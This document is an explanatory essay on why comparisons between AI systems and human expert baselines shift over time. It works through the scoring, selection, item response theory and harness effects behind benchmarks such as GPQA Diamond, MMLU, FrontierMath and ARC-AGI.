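# Measuring AI progress against a constant group of human experts

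## What a gap between AI and experts consists of

Researchers usually compare AI with people using a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer or an outside group runs an AI system on the tasks, has some people attempt the same or similar ones, and reports both scores. Over several years, these reports seem to show AI catching up with experts. But if experts led by 20 points last year and lead by 5 points this year, the AI system may have improved by 15 points, or it may not have improved at all.

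Some vocabulary helps to see why. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the tasks that the AI system also attempts. Those people are the comparison group: their performance stands for "human" or "expert". One round of measurement in a series repeated over the years is a wave. The gap is the AI score minus the expert score on stated tasks under stated conditions, so an expert lead of 20 points is a gap of −20:

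gap = score(system, tasks, conditions) − score(people, tasks, conditions)

The right-hand side depends on the system, the tasks, the people, and the conditions, which include the scoring. A change in any of these can change the gap from one wave to the next. In the invented cases below, AI scored 50% and experts 70% last year.

| What changed since last year | AI this year | Experts this year |
|---|---|---|
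| The system improved | 65% | 70% |
| The tasks became much easier | 91% | 96% |
| The tasks became much harder | 4% | 9% |
| The testers recruited less skilled people | 50% | 55% |
| The experts had less time | 50% | 55% |

In every row, the experts end up 5 points ahead, but only the first row involves any AI progress. The last two rows have identical scores, so even someone who sees all four scores cannot tell whether the experts were weaker or had less time. In practice, several factors change at once.

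### People, conditions and scoring

"Human" can mean very different groups. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems on ten mental faculties. It calls for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, instead uses 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, each of whom is paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Both choices suit their purpose, but a system could overtake the first group long before the second. Many other comparison groups are chosen less carefully. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes samples chosen because they were easy to get, such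 as graduate students, and cites reviews of human baselines that found small samples and missing uncertainty estimates.

The gap also depends on how the experts' attempts are summarized. At least two experts attempt each task in *TasteVal*, and the best attempt becomes the baseline. If each expert independently had a 60% chance of solving a pass-or-fail task, the best of two attempts would succeed 84% of the time and the best of three about 94%. Adding a third expert would therefore raise the expert score by about 10 points, even if the experts were no more skilled.

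Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Where these differ, a score may misrepresent what either side can do, a concern that *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) adopts from earlier work in cognitive science. However, equal conditions within one wave do not guarantee equal conditions across waves. The experts in *TasteVal* have the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant (Claude Opus 4.8) as the systems, though they may not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This is a careful design for a single comparison, but it makes an AI system part of the human baseline. If a later wave supplied a newer assistant, the expert score could rise even if the experts themselves had not changed.

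An AI's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the software around it. They concede that the measured intelligence then depends on the harness. Someone buying the product would count a better harness around an old model as progress, while someone studying the model would count it as a change in test conditions. Either convention can work, provided that every wave of testing follows the same one.

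Estimates of a model's ability can differ even when the questions are identical. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combined results from two public sources on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One source gave the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, while the other gave only whether the answer was right. The estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two procedures.

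Scoring can also drift when nobody changes the rules. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise appeared within individual voters and remained after controlling for the language and difficulty of the prompts, though these controls relied on tags because the data contain no prompt text. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, so voters became harder to please without changing their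 minds about which model was better.

This drift was large enough to hide real progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole platform rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%. If the same judges grade experts and AI in the same wave, a stricter standard lowers both scores, so at least part of its effect on the gap should cancel. If evaluators reuse an old human score and grade only the new system, the stricter standard lowers only the AI's score and makes the AI look worse than it is.

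Drift can also make a system look better than it is. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers tuned an AI evaluator to people's ratings of research ideas in a first wave and used it to select ideas for a second. The apparent gains vanished once they corrected for drift with a repeated control. In AI testing, a frozen reference model can serve as that control. Evaluators keep this AI system unchanged and re-test it in every wave, so any change in its score beyond chance reveals a change in the procedure. When Chen and colleagues tried a version of this, estimating each month's drift from other models' pairs, the average trend on a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

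### Why new tasks change the gap

Test makers have good reasons to replace tasks. One is saturation, which occurs when leading systems score so high on a test that their scores no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. They distinguish it from reaching human level, since systems that have all passed the human score may still differ measurably from one another. Another reason is contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in a system's training data, which lets the system score well from memory. A new test fixes both problems, but the old human baseline does not apply to it. Romero and colleagues note that a baseline is not very useful once a harder benchmark has replaced the one it was measured on.

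Testing a new group of experts on the new tasks does not fully repair this, because percentage points do not have a constant meaning. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, observes that a success rate tells us little unless we know how demanding the tasks were, and argues that an estimate of capability should stay put when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, tries to provide such an estimate. It places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks ("items") on one scale. The two-parameter version, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models, is

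p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the probability that a test-taker with the given ability succeeds on the item, and exp is the exponential function. The item's difficulty is the level of ability at which success and failure are equally likely. Its discrimination, a, is a positive number that measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

Suppose an expert has ability 0.85, an AI system has ability 0, and every item on a test has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The expert's chance of success on an item is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.85)) = 1 / (1 + 0.427), or about 70%. The AI's is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, which gives last year's 20-point lead. If the difficulty of every item falls to −2.3 and both abilities stay the same, the expert gets 96% and the AI 91%. If the difficulty rises to 3.15 instead, they get 9% and 4%. These are the second and third rows of the table.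 The lead also depends on discrimination. At difficulty 0 with a = 2, the expert would get 85% and lead by 35 points.

Logits remove the distortion that comes from difficulty. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the logit is their natural logarithm. A 50% chance is even odds and 0 logits; a 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3 and about 0.85 logits. In the formula, the logit equals a(ability − difficulty), so when a is 1, one unit of ability is one logit. The expert's lead in the example is 0.85 logits on the medium, easy and hard tests alike. (Conventions differ. NCES's *The Two-Parameter Logistic Model*, part of the documentation for the main US national school tests, multiplies a by 1.7, which changes the size of the unit.)

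All this assumes that one difficulty value per item fits everyone. Takayama and Shimizu state that assumption for different groups of models, and it is harder to meet when half of the test-takers are human. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same items, given a good proxy for difficulty. But some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI. To the extent that a test contains such tasks, even the gap in logits depends on which ones the test's makers picked.

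The scale also has no natural zero or unit, so analysts who fit the formula to two different tests cannot compare their results until they convert one scale to the other. Linking means estimating that conversion from shared test-takers or shared items. Tasks that stay unchanged across waves, or that two tests share, are called anchor items. If the anchor items come out 0.8 units harder on the new scale than on the old one, and the units match, subtracting 0.8 from every new ability puts both waves on the old scale. A different choice of anchors would have given a somewhat different figure, and link error is the uncertainty that the conversion adds to a comparison over time. The National Research Council's *Glossary* (1999), written for American school tests, reserves the stricter term "equating" for test forms with the same content specifications and identical administration. Benchmarks built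 by different teams in different years will rarely meet those conditions.

Finally, a score can be norm-referenced or criterion-referenced. A norm-referenced score, the kind Burnell and colleagues propose, gives a test-taker's position within a population, such as "better than 80% of the sample". A criterion-referenced score compares performance with a written standard that does not depend on who else takes the test, such as how many two-digit numbers someone can remember. Norm-referenced scores change when the population changes, even if the test-taker stays the same, which is why Romero and colleagues consider a population of AI models too volatile to use as a reference. Criterion-referenced scores avoid that problem, but they do not show how many people could meet the standard.

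### Three questions that need different frames

A fixed reference frame is a set of tasks, people, conditions and scoring that evaluators keep the same, or link by known conversions, so that they can compare results from different years. How much of this frame they need depends on the question they are asking.

The speed of AI progress can be measured without a human baseline. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve like the one above to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). But the resulting unit means little by itself, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability of 2.6 amounts to.

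The distance between AI and experts cannot be measured that way. People and systems have to be placed on the same scale, though one wave of measurement may be enough. Dating when AI passed experts is harder still, because errors in both the human and AI series affect the date. If experts lead by 0.85 logits and AI gains 0.5 logits a year, the crossing is 1.7 years away. If the expert level is really 0.25 logits higher, the crossing comes half a year later. In general, the error in the date is the error in the human level divided by the yearly gain, so the same baseline error shifts the date more when progress is slow. The date also depends on whether "experts" means the median of the comparison group or its best member.

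Several groups rely on the answers. Forecasters extrapolate the trend, and Ho and colleagues extend it to October 2028. Safety evaluators compare AI systems with people to judge how dangerous a capability is. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developers should state how many people took the human test and how it differed from the AI's, or justify another reference point if they have no human baseline. Romero and colleagues argue that policymakers and the public need comparisons with humans to understand which jobs AI can automate and what risks it brings.

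Five approaches are meant to keep such comparisons valid over time. Repeated surveys give the same tasks to matched samples of people in every wave. Statistical linking estimates conversions between benchmarks as they change. A third approach measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Scales of task demand rate what each task requires against written criteria, so that new tasks can be added to an existing scale. The fifth approach replaces both people and tasks over time, with enough overlap between old and new to estimate the effect of each replacement.

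## Who the experts behind published scores were

Keeping the human group constant requires knowing who was in it. On nearly every well-known test, "expert" has meant a different group of people, and some tests have several human scores from groups with little in common.

### Three human scores for one science test

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, is a multiple-choice test of biology, physics and chemistry with four options per question. Specialists wrote the questions, and other experts, who held or were pursuing a PhD in the same field, tried to answer them. "Skilled non-experts", who held or were pursuing PhDs in other fields, also tried. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives average scores of 65% for the experts and 34% for the non-experts, although the non-experts could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question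 on average.

AI developers usually report results on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which places groups of people on the scale that Ho and colleagues built for models, lists three human scores for it:

| Comparison group | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Experts who checked the questions for GPQA's makers | 81.2% |
| PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited later | 69.7% |
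| Skilled non-experts who checked the questions for GPQA's makers | 21.9% |

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that the company's o1 model was the first to surpass human experts on Diamond. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3% and its preview version 73.3%. Both scored higher than the experts OpenAI had recruited but lower than the experts recruited by the benchmark's makers, so OpenAI would have reported that AI was still behind if it had used the original human baseline.

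The text of OpenAI's post describes the recruits only as "experts with PhDs". It does not state how many there were, what they were paid, how long they had or whether they could search the web. *FrontierScience*, a later OpenAI paper, attributes an expert baseline of 70% to Rein and colleagues, but the number appears to be the score of OpenAI's own recruits.

The makers' figures have a different problem, which is that the human scores come from the same answers the makers used to pick Diamond's questions. Two experts and three non-experts answered each question. A question entered Diamond only if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both experts got it right, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* mentions only the case where both were right, but if that were the only case, the experts would have scored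 100%.)

This limited the possible scores in advance. At most one of the three non-experts answered each Diamond question correctly, so their average score could not exceed 33%, however skilled they were. At least one of the two experts answered each question correctly, so the experts' average could not be below 50%.

This selection also explains how skilled people with web access scored below the 25% expected from guessing. If each non-expert guessed, all three would fail on 42% of the questions and exactly one would succeed on another 42%. Diamond keeps only these questions, so no non-expert would be right on half of them and one of the three would be right on the other half, for an average score of 17%. If each non-expert instead had a 34% chance on every question, which was their average before the selection, the same calculation gives 20%. Their score of 22% is therefore roughly what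 to expect after the selection from people who would otherwise score 34%, and is not evidence that the questions misled them.

The selection raises the experts' score. If each of the two experts has a 65% chance of getting any question right, both are right on 42% of the questions and exactly one is right on 46%. The experts would score 74% on Diamond if it kept all of these questions, and 100% if it kept only those that both got right. The real rule is between these two, and so is the experts' actual score of 81.2%. Some of the rise is legitimate, because the rule also removes faulty questions whose official answers experts would reject. But some of it is luck, and readers can't tell how much from the score alone.

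OpenAI's recruits answered questions that had already been selected using other people's answers, so luck in that first round could not raise the recruits' score. Experts as able as the first group should therefore score below 81%. In this respect, 69.7% is the better estimate of what PhD-level experts can do on Diamond. But so little is known about the recruits that nobody can say how much of the 11.5-point difference comes from selection and how much from the people or their conditions.

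### An estimate that became a baseline

MMLU has two well-known human scores, one measured and one estimated. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated "expert-level" accuracy using the score of the 95th-percentile candidate on the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such figure, they made "an educated guess". These estimates averaged 89.8%.

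No group of experts took the test to produce the 89.8% figure. One person who matched it in every subject would have to rank near the top 5% of candidates in law, medicine, physics and dozens of other fields. The figure makes more sense as a separate target for each subject, but even then it describes a top candidate, whereas GPQA's figures describe the average specialist.

AI systems took about four years to cover the 55 points between these two human scores. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020, which was already higher than the crowd workers' score. In results OpenAI published in September 2024, GPT-4o scored 88.0%, 1.8 points below the estimated expert level, and o1 scored 90.8%, one point above it. A two-point error in that estimate, in either direction, would change which of these two models had reached expert level.

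### Individuals, teams and pools

A human score also depends on how testers combine the people they test, as a mathematics contest shows. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath competition* invited mathematicians to compete in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2025. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty people took part, in eight teams that were mostly split evenly between outstanding undergraduates and subject specialists. They attempted 23 problems, as did OpenAI's o4-mini.

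| Who solved the problems | Share solved |
|---|---|
| The average team | 19% |
| o4-mini | 22% |
| The best team | 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | about 35% |

o4-mini beat the average team by less than one problem, so Epoch AI treats the two as roughly equal. It lost to the best team, and lost by a wide margin to all the teams combined. All of these results come from the same people on the same afternoon.

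The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists the pooled 35% as the score of a "Committee of Domain Experts", but the eight teams never worked as a committee. The pool had eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had one. Converting between average and pooled scores requires each team's result on each problem, which Epoch published. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the pool would have solved 81% of them. It solved only 35% because the teams tended to solve the same ones.

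Pooling raises AI scores as well. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted every problem that any model had solved in any run, and reached 57% of the benchmark. Comparing that with the average team would be as lopsided as comparing one run of o4-mini with eight teams. (The contest used only a small selection of the problems, so 57% and 35% are not directly comparable either.)

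Even the 19% is a score for teams of four or five people, not for individual mathematicians. It may also understate what a well-matched team could do, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields. Epoch tried to estimate a human score for the full benchmark, where 40% of the problems come from the hardest tier, compared with 70% in the contest. Reweighting by tier gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the pool. But the same method gave 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch therefore doubted the adjustment, and settled on a human baseline "somewhere between 30-50%".

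Some tests combine people's answers by majority vote. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. For six of the tasks, SuperGLUE's makers paid crowd workers $23.75 an hour and admitted only those who scored at or above the median in a training round. They then took the majority answer of five workers on each of 100 questions per task. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. A system that scored 90% would then fall short of "human performance" even though it did better than every worker who contributed to that score.

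### Professionals and their working conditions

More recent studies often recruit people with greater care. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) hired professionals from 44 occupations to create *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of realistic office work. Recruits needed at least four years of experience (they averaged 14) and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. A professional completed each task, and others in the same occupation compared that work with AI versions without being told which was which. The best system, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

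The human baseline here is one professional's response to a task based on the kind of work they do. This could favour the human side, because whoever writes a request knows best what it requires. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

An AI system can win or tie more than 50% of comparisons and still lose more often than it wins, because when each side wins equally often, the AI's wins and ties add up to 50% plus half the share of ties. With the AI's rate of wins and ties at 47.6%, the professionals' work won the other 52.4% of comparisons. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When other graders reviewed a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its version in 23% of their ratings. A better prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage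 points, about twice the gap between 47.6% and 50%.

Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that increasingly strong models could eventually replace the human work as the baseline. The test could then keep ranking new systems, but its win rates would no longer measure how those systems compare with experts.

Conditions differ even between careful studies published in the same year. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, barred its experts from using AI. It enforced the ban with screenshots from the hiring platform and by comparing submissions with AI answers. *TasteVal* allowed an AI coding assistant. It also counts the best attempt on each task, while *ABC-Bench* reports the mean score, so the two would give AI different scores to beat even with the same people. The table compares the conditions in *ABC-Bench* with those behind the other scores.

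| Test | People | Pay | Time and tools | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's recruits | Experts with PhDs; number not given | Not given | Not given | 69.7% |
| FrontierMath contest | About 40, in eight teams | Prizes of $400 to $1,000; $150 for the others | 4.5 hours; internet and code, but no generative AI | Team average or pool |
| GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | "Well compensated" | About 6.7 hours per task on average, by their own report | One professional's work per task |
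| *ABC-Bench* | Biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience | $200 per completed task | Up to five hours; no AI | Mean score |

### Audits of human baselines

These cases are well known, so they could be unrepresentative. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied a checklist to a broader set of 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. To create the checklist, they reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation and condensed the resulting recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable claims about differences between people and AI.

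Besides small samples and missing uncertainty estimates, Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, cite a third fault from this review, that people and models often faced different test questions. A sample can be as small as one person. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's table, the "Skilled Generalist" score on a mathematics test called MATH comes from one computer science PhD student, who got 40%. The "Top Performer" score of 90% comes from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These two people performed very differently on MATH, but their scores are weak evidence about either group.

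Adding missing expert scores from other studies can lead to comparisons between mismatched tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, audited the chemical and biological safety tests in three AI developers' reports. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human expert scores, so Reed and colleagues added scores from other studies. Gemini then appeared to beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the others. However, Reed and colleagues point out that on a virology test, the experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. On that test, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one option, but 35% and 44% when they had to identify every correct one.

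Many benchmarks have no human baseline to audit. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. Only 16% of the studies in that review used statistical methods to compare models, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*.

Better reporting is feasible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe how they recruited people and got them to perform well, and *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results, charts its experts' degrees and countries of origin. But even with better reporting, the group of experts still differs from one test to the next.

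### When a rough baseline is enough

The choice of experts and the errors in their scores often matter little when the gap between the AI and the experts is large. A rough baseline is enough to show who is ahead if the AI's score lies outside the whole range of plausible human scores. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU was far below expert level even if the expert estimate of 89.8% was wrong by 20 points. On GPQA, *FrontierScience* gives 39% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later. The two groups of experts on Diamond scored 70% and 81%, so GPT-4 was well below them and GPT-5.2 well above them whichever group is used.

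The reply is weaker for claims about the size of the gap. GPT-5.2 leads by 11 or 22 points, depending on the comparison group, and if evaluators switch groups between waves, they add 11.5 points to the apparent change in the gap. Reusing one fixed human score avoids this because its error cancels when the same test is repeated. The change in the gap then equals the change in the AI's score, and the comparison includes no new information about people.

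Near parity, the reply fails altogether, because the choice of baseline decides who is ahead. Both o1 on Diamond and o4-mini in the FrontierMath contest were above one defensible human score and below another. Chance adds to the problem. If one expert answers each of Diamond's 198 questions and gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. The margin on the difference between that expert score and o1's is about 9 points if the two are treated as independent, and o1 led OpenAI's recruits by only 7.6. (Because both answered the same questions, the true margin is probably somewhat smaller.)

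The claims that attract the most interest, that AI has matched or just passed experts, all fall in this region. Waiting until AI has a clear lead establishes which scores higher, but not when AI passed the experts, and by then its score may be close to the maximum. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, which was clearly above both expert scores and at most 8 points below the highest achievable score.

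## How changing tests break the comparison

Suppose experts score 80% on a test and an AI model scores 60%. The odds of success are 4 to 1 for the experts and 1.5 to 1 for the model, so the experts lead by ln(4 / 1.5), or 0.98 logits. A year later, the test's makers release a harder version and the same model scores 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the experts still lead by 0.98 logits, their odds are 2.67 times the model's, and they score about 12%. The gap in scores has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 7, although neither the experts nor the model has changed.

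That assumes someone tests the experts again. If evaluators instead compare the old expert score of 80% with the model's new score of 5%, the gap seems to have grown to 75 points.

Logits give the right answer here only because the scores in the example are exact. On a real test of 100 questions, with one attempt per question on each side, the 95% margin of error on the experts' lead would be about 0.63 logits for the original version and 1.08 for the harder one, where the model gets only five questions right. A lead of 0.98 logits would be clear on the original version but could be due to chance on the harder one. Linking methods, such as the index Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, therefore get little information from a new test that is far too hard for the systems that take it.

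### New versions that reset the gap

The ARC Prize Foundation designs every version of its ARC-AGI tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids and must work out the rule that transforms one grid into another. The third version consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describe the human testing behind each version.

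| Version | Released | People tested | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 316 people, in a separate study in 2024 | Tasks solved |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Over 400 untrained people | Tasks solved |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Outside testers who played each game during production | Actions needed, compared with people |

Researchers collected a new human baseline for each version, but the three baselines are not comparable. The 2024 study used the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, while official AI scores come from a private set. It collected just over 1,700 attempts, or about four per task. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation used its participants to make sure that every task was solvable, so the 100% human figure does not mean that a typical person would solve every task. The 100% for ARC-AGI-3 is also partly a result of selection, because only games that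 passed human testing entered the final sets.

The tasks also became harder for people, who take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task. The best-known contest entry of 2024 reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the winning entry of 2025 reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and leading AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Read as one series, these scores would suggest that AI got worse over two years in which it improved quickly. Nobody has estimated how much of the fall between versions comes from difficulty that people also face and how much comes from the search for tasks that are hard for AI in particular.

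The foundation does not present them as one series. Its stated goal is to measure what separates AI from human-level general intelligence at a given time, a gap that *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target". Choosing tasks this way is useful for finding the remaining weaknesses of AI, but it reopens the gap with each version, so the size of the gap can't be compared between versions. (METR, which measures the length of task that AI can complete, also changed its task suite in January 2026.)

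FrontierMath grew by adding harder problems. Epoch AI launched its most difficult level, Tier 4, in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), puts the best AI score at launch at about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

AI scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in fourteen months, but there is apparently no expert score to compare them with. FrontierMath's human baseline comes from a contest mathematicians took part in in March 2025, four months before Tier 4 existed, and nobody seems to have repeated it. If AI passed expert mathematicians on these problems during those fourteen months, we can't tell from the scores when it happened.

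### Repairs to faulty questions

The two Tier 4 scores also come from different sets of problems. The first is for the original 50, and the second is for a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

This was far too little to explain the rise. If the same 42% error rate applied to Tier 4 and each error made it impossible to get credit for a correct answer, a model that scored 5% on the original set would have scored about 9% on the problems without errors. The repair matters much more for high scores, because a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the original set.

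Repairs can also change the human baseline. In the 2025 contest, at least one team solved 8 of the 23 problems, while o4-mini solved 5, a gap of 13 percentage points. If five of the problems that neither side solved proved faulty and Epoch removed them, the scores would become 8 and 5 out of 18, and the gap would grow to 17 points. If only the official answers were wrong, Epoch could mark the stored human answers again without recruiting anyone. If it had to reword a problem, the old attempts would no longer count, because the mathematicians had answered a different question.

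SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, has similar faults. It asks AI to fix 500 real software problems and runs automatic tests on each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

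Together, these faults could favour AI over people. The tests accompanied the fix that the project's own programmers wrote, so they accept that fix. A model that has memorised it can pass even if the tests are too narrow, while a skilled programmer who writes a different but equally good fix can fail. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit examined the tests and the models' exposure to the problems but did not produce a new score for programmers working under the same conditions as AI.

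Faults like these are common. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 40 had documented problems such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination. A comparison that runs for years will therefore need repairs to its tests, and the people who maintain it will need the original human answers to make them.

### Two scores on the same day

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

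The test counts each move in the game but not the reasoning or tool calls between moves, and this probably explains much of the difference. A model that loses track of what it has learned about a game may have to make more moves to relearn it.

Memory seems to have mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's harness retained its reasoning and compressed its history.

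The games and the human action counts were the same for both runs, so ARC Prize did not need to test people again, and the 37-point difference comes entirely from the AI side. Whether Astra reached human level still depends on the harness. ARC Prize considers ARC-AGI-3 beaten when a system needs no more actions than people on games it has never seen, averaged over the private set. It reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

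People remember what they were thinking several moves ago, so the adapter arguably tests AI under conditions closer to human ones. The Standard harness does not depend on one company's features, so it is better for comparing models from different developers or years. Evaluators could publish both scores in every wave. But it is a mistake to compare an old score from one harness with a new score from the other, as many news reports did with Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. Those scores are 92 points apart, but the improvement was 55 points when both models used the Standard harness.

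### Leakage and practice

Leakage distorts the comparison even when scores are converted to logits, because a leaked question becomes easier only for AI, whereas a harder test changes the difficulty for both sides. In the opening example, the model scored 60% and the experts 80%. Suppose a fifth of the questions now leak into the model's training data and it memorizes the answers. It still gets 60% of the other questions right, so its total rises to 68%. The gap falls from 20 points to 12, and from 0.98 logits to 0.63, without any improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. Testing the experts again would not help, because their score of 80% is still correct.

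Keeping the questions private prevents this kind of memorization, but models may still gain an advantage from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, the private ones would contain little that was new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether intentionally or not.

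A published line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data in training. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, and the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct pairs, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. This does not show that the private puzzles had leaked, since the public ones use the same code, or how many points the familiarity was worth.

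The human baseline is harder to interpret because the foundation compared people who had not trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI with systems that may have had an enormous amount of practice. This may not matter for measuring what AI can do with these puzzles. But ARC-AGI was designed to measure how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, and that requires either people with similar practice or puzzles unlike any public example. The foundation now recommends the second option.

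### Does hiding the questions help?

A frame that spans several years would depend on anchor items, and keeping those items secret does not seem to protect them. Akhtar and colleagues report in the abstract of their February 2026 preprint that hiding test data "shows no protective effect" against saturation, while benchmarks curated by experts resist it better than crowdsourced ones.

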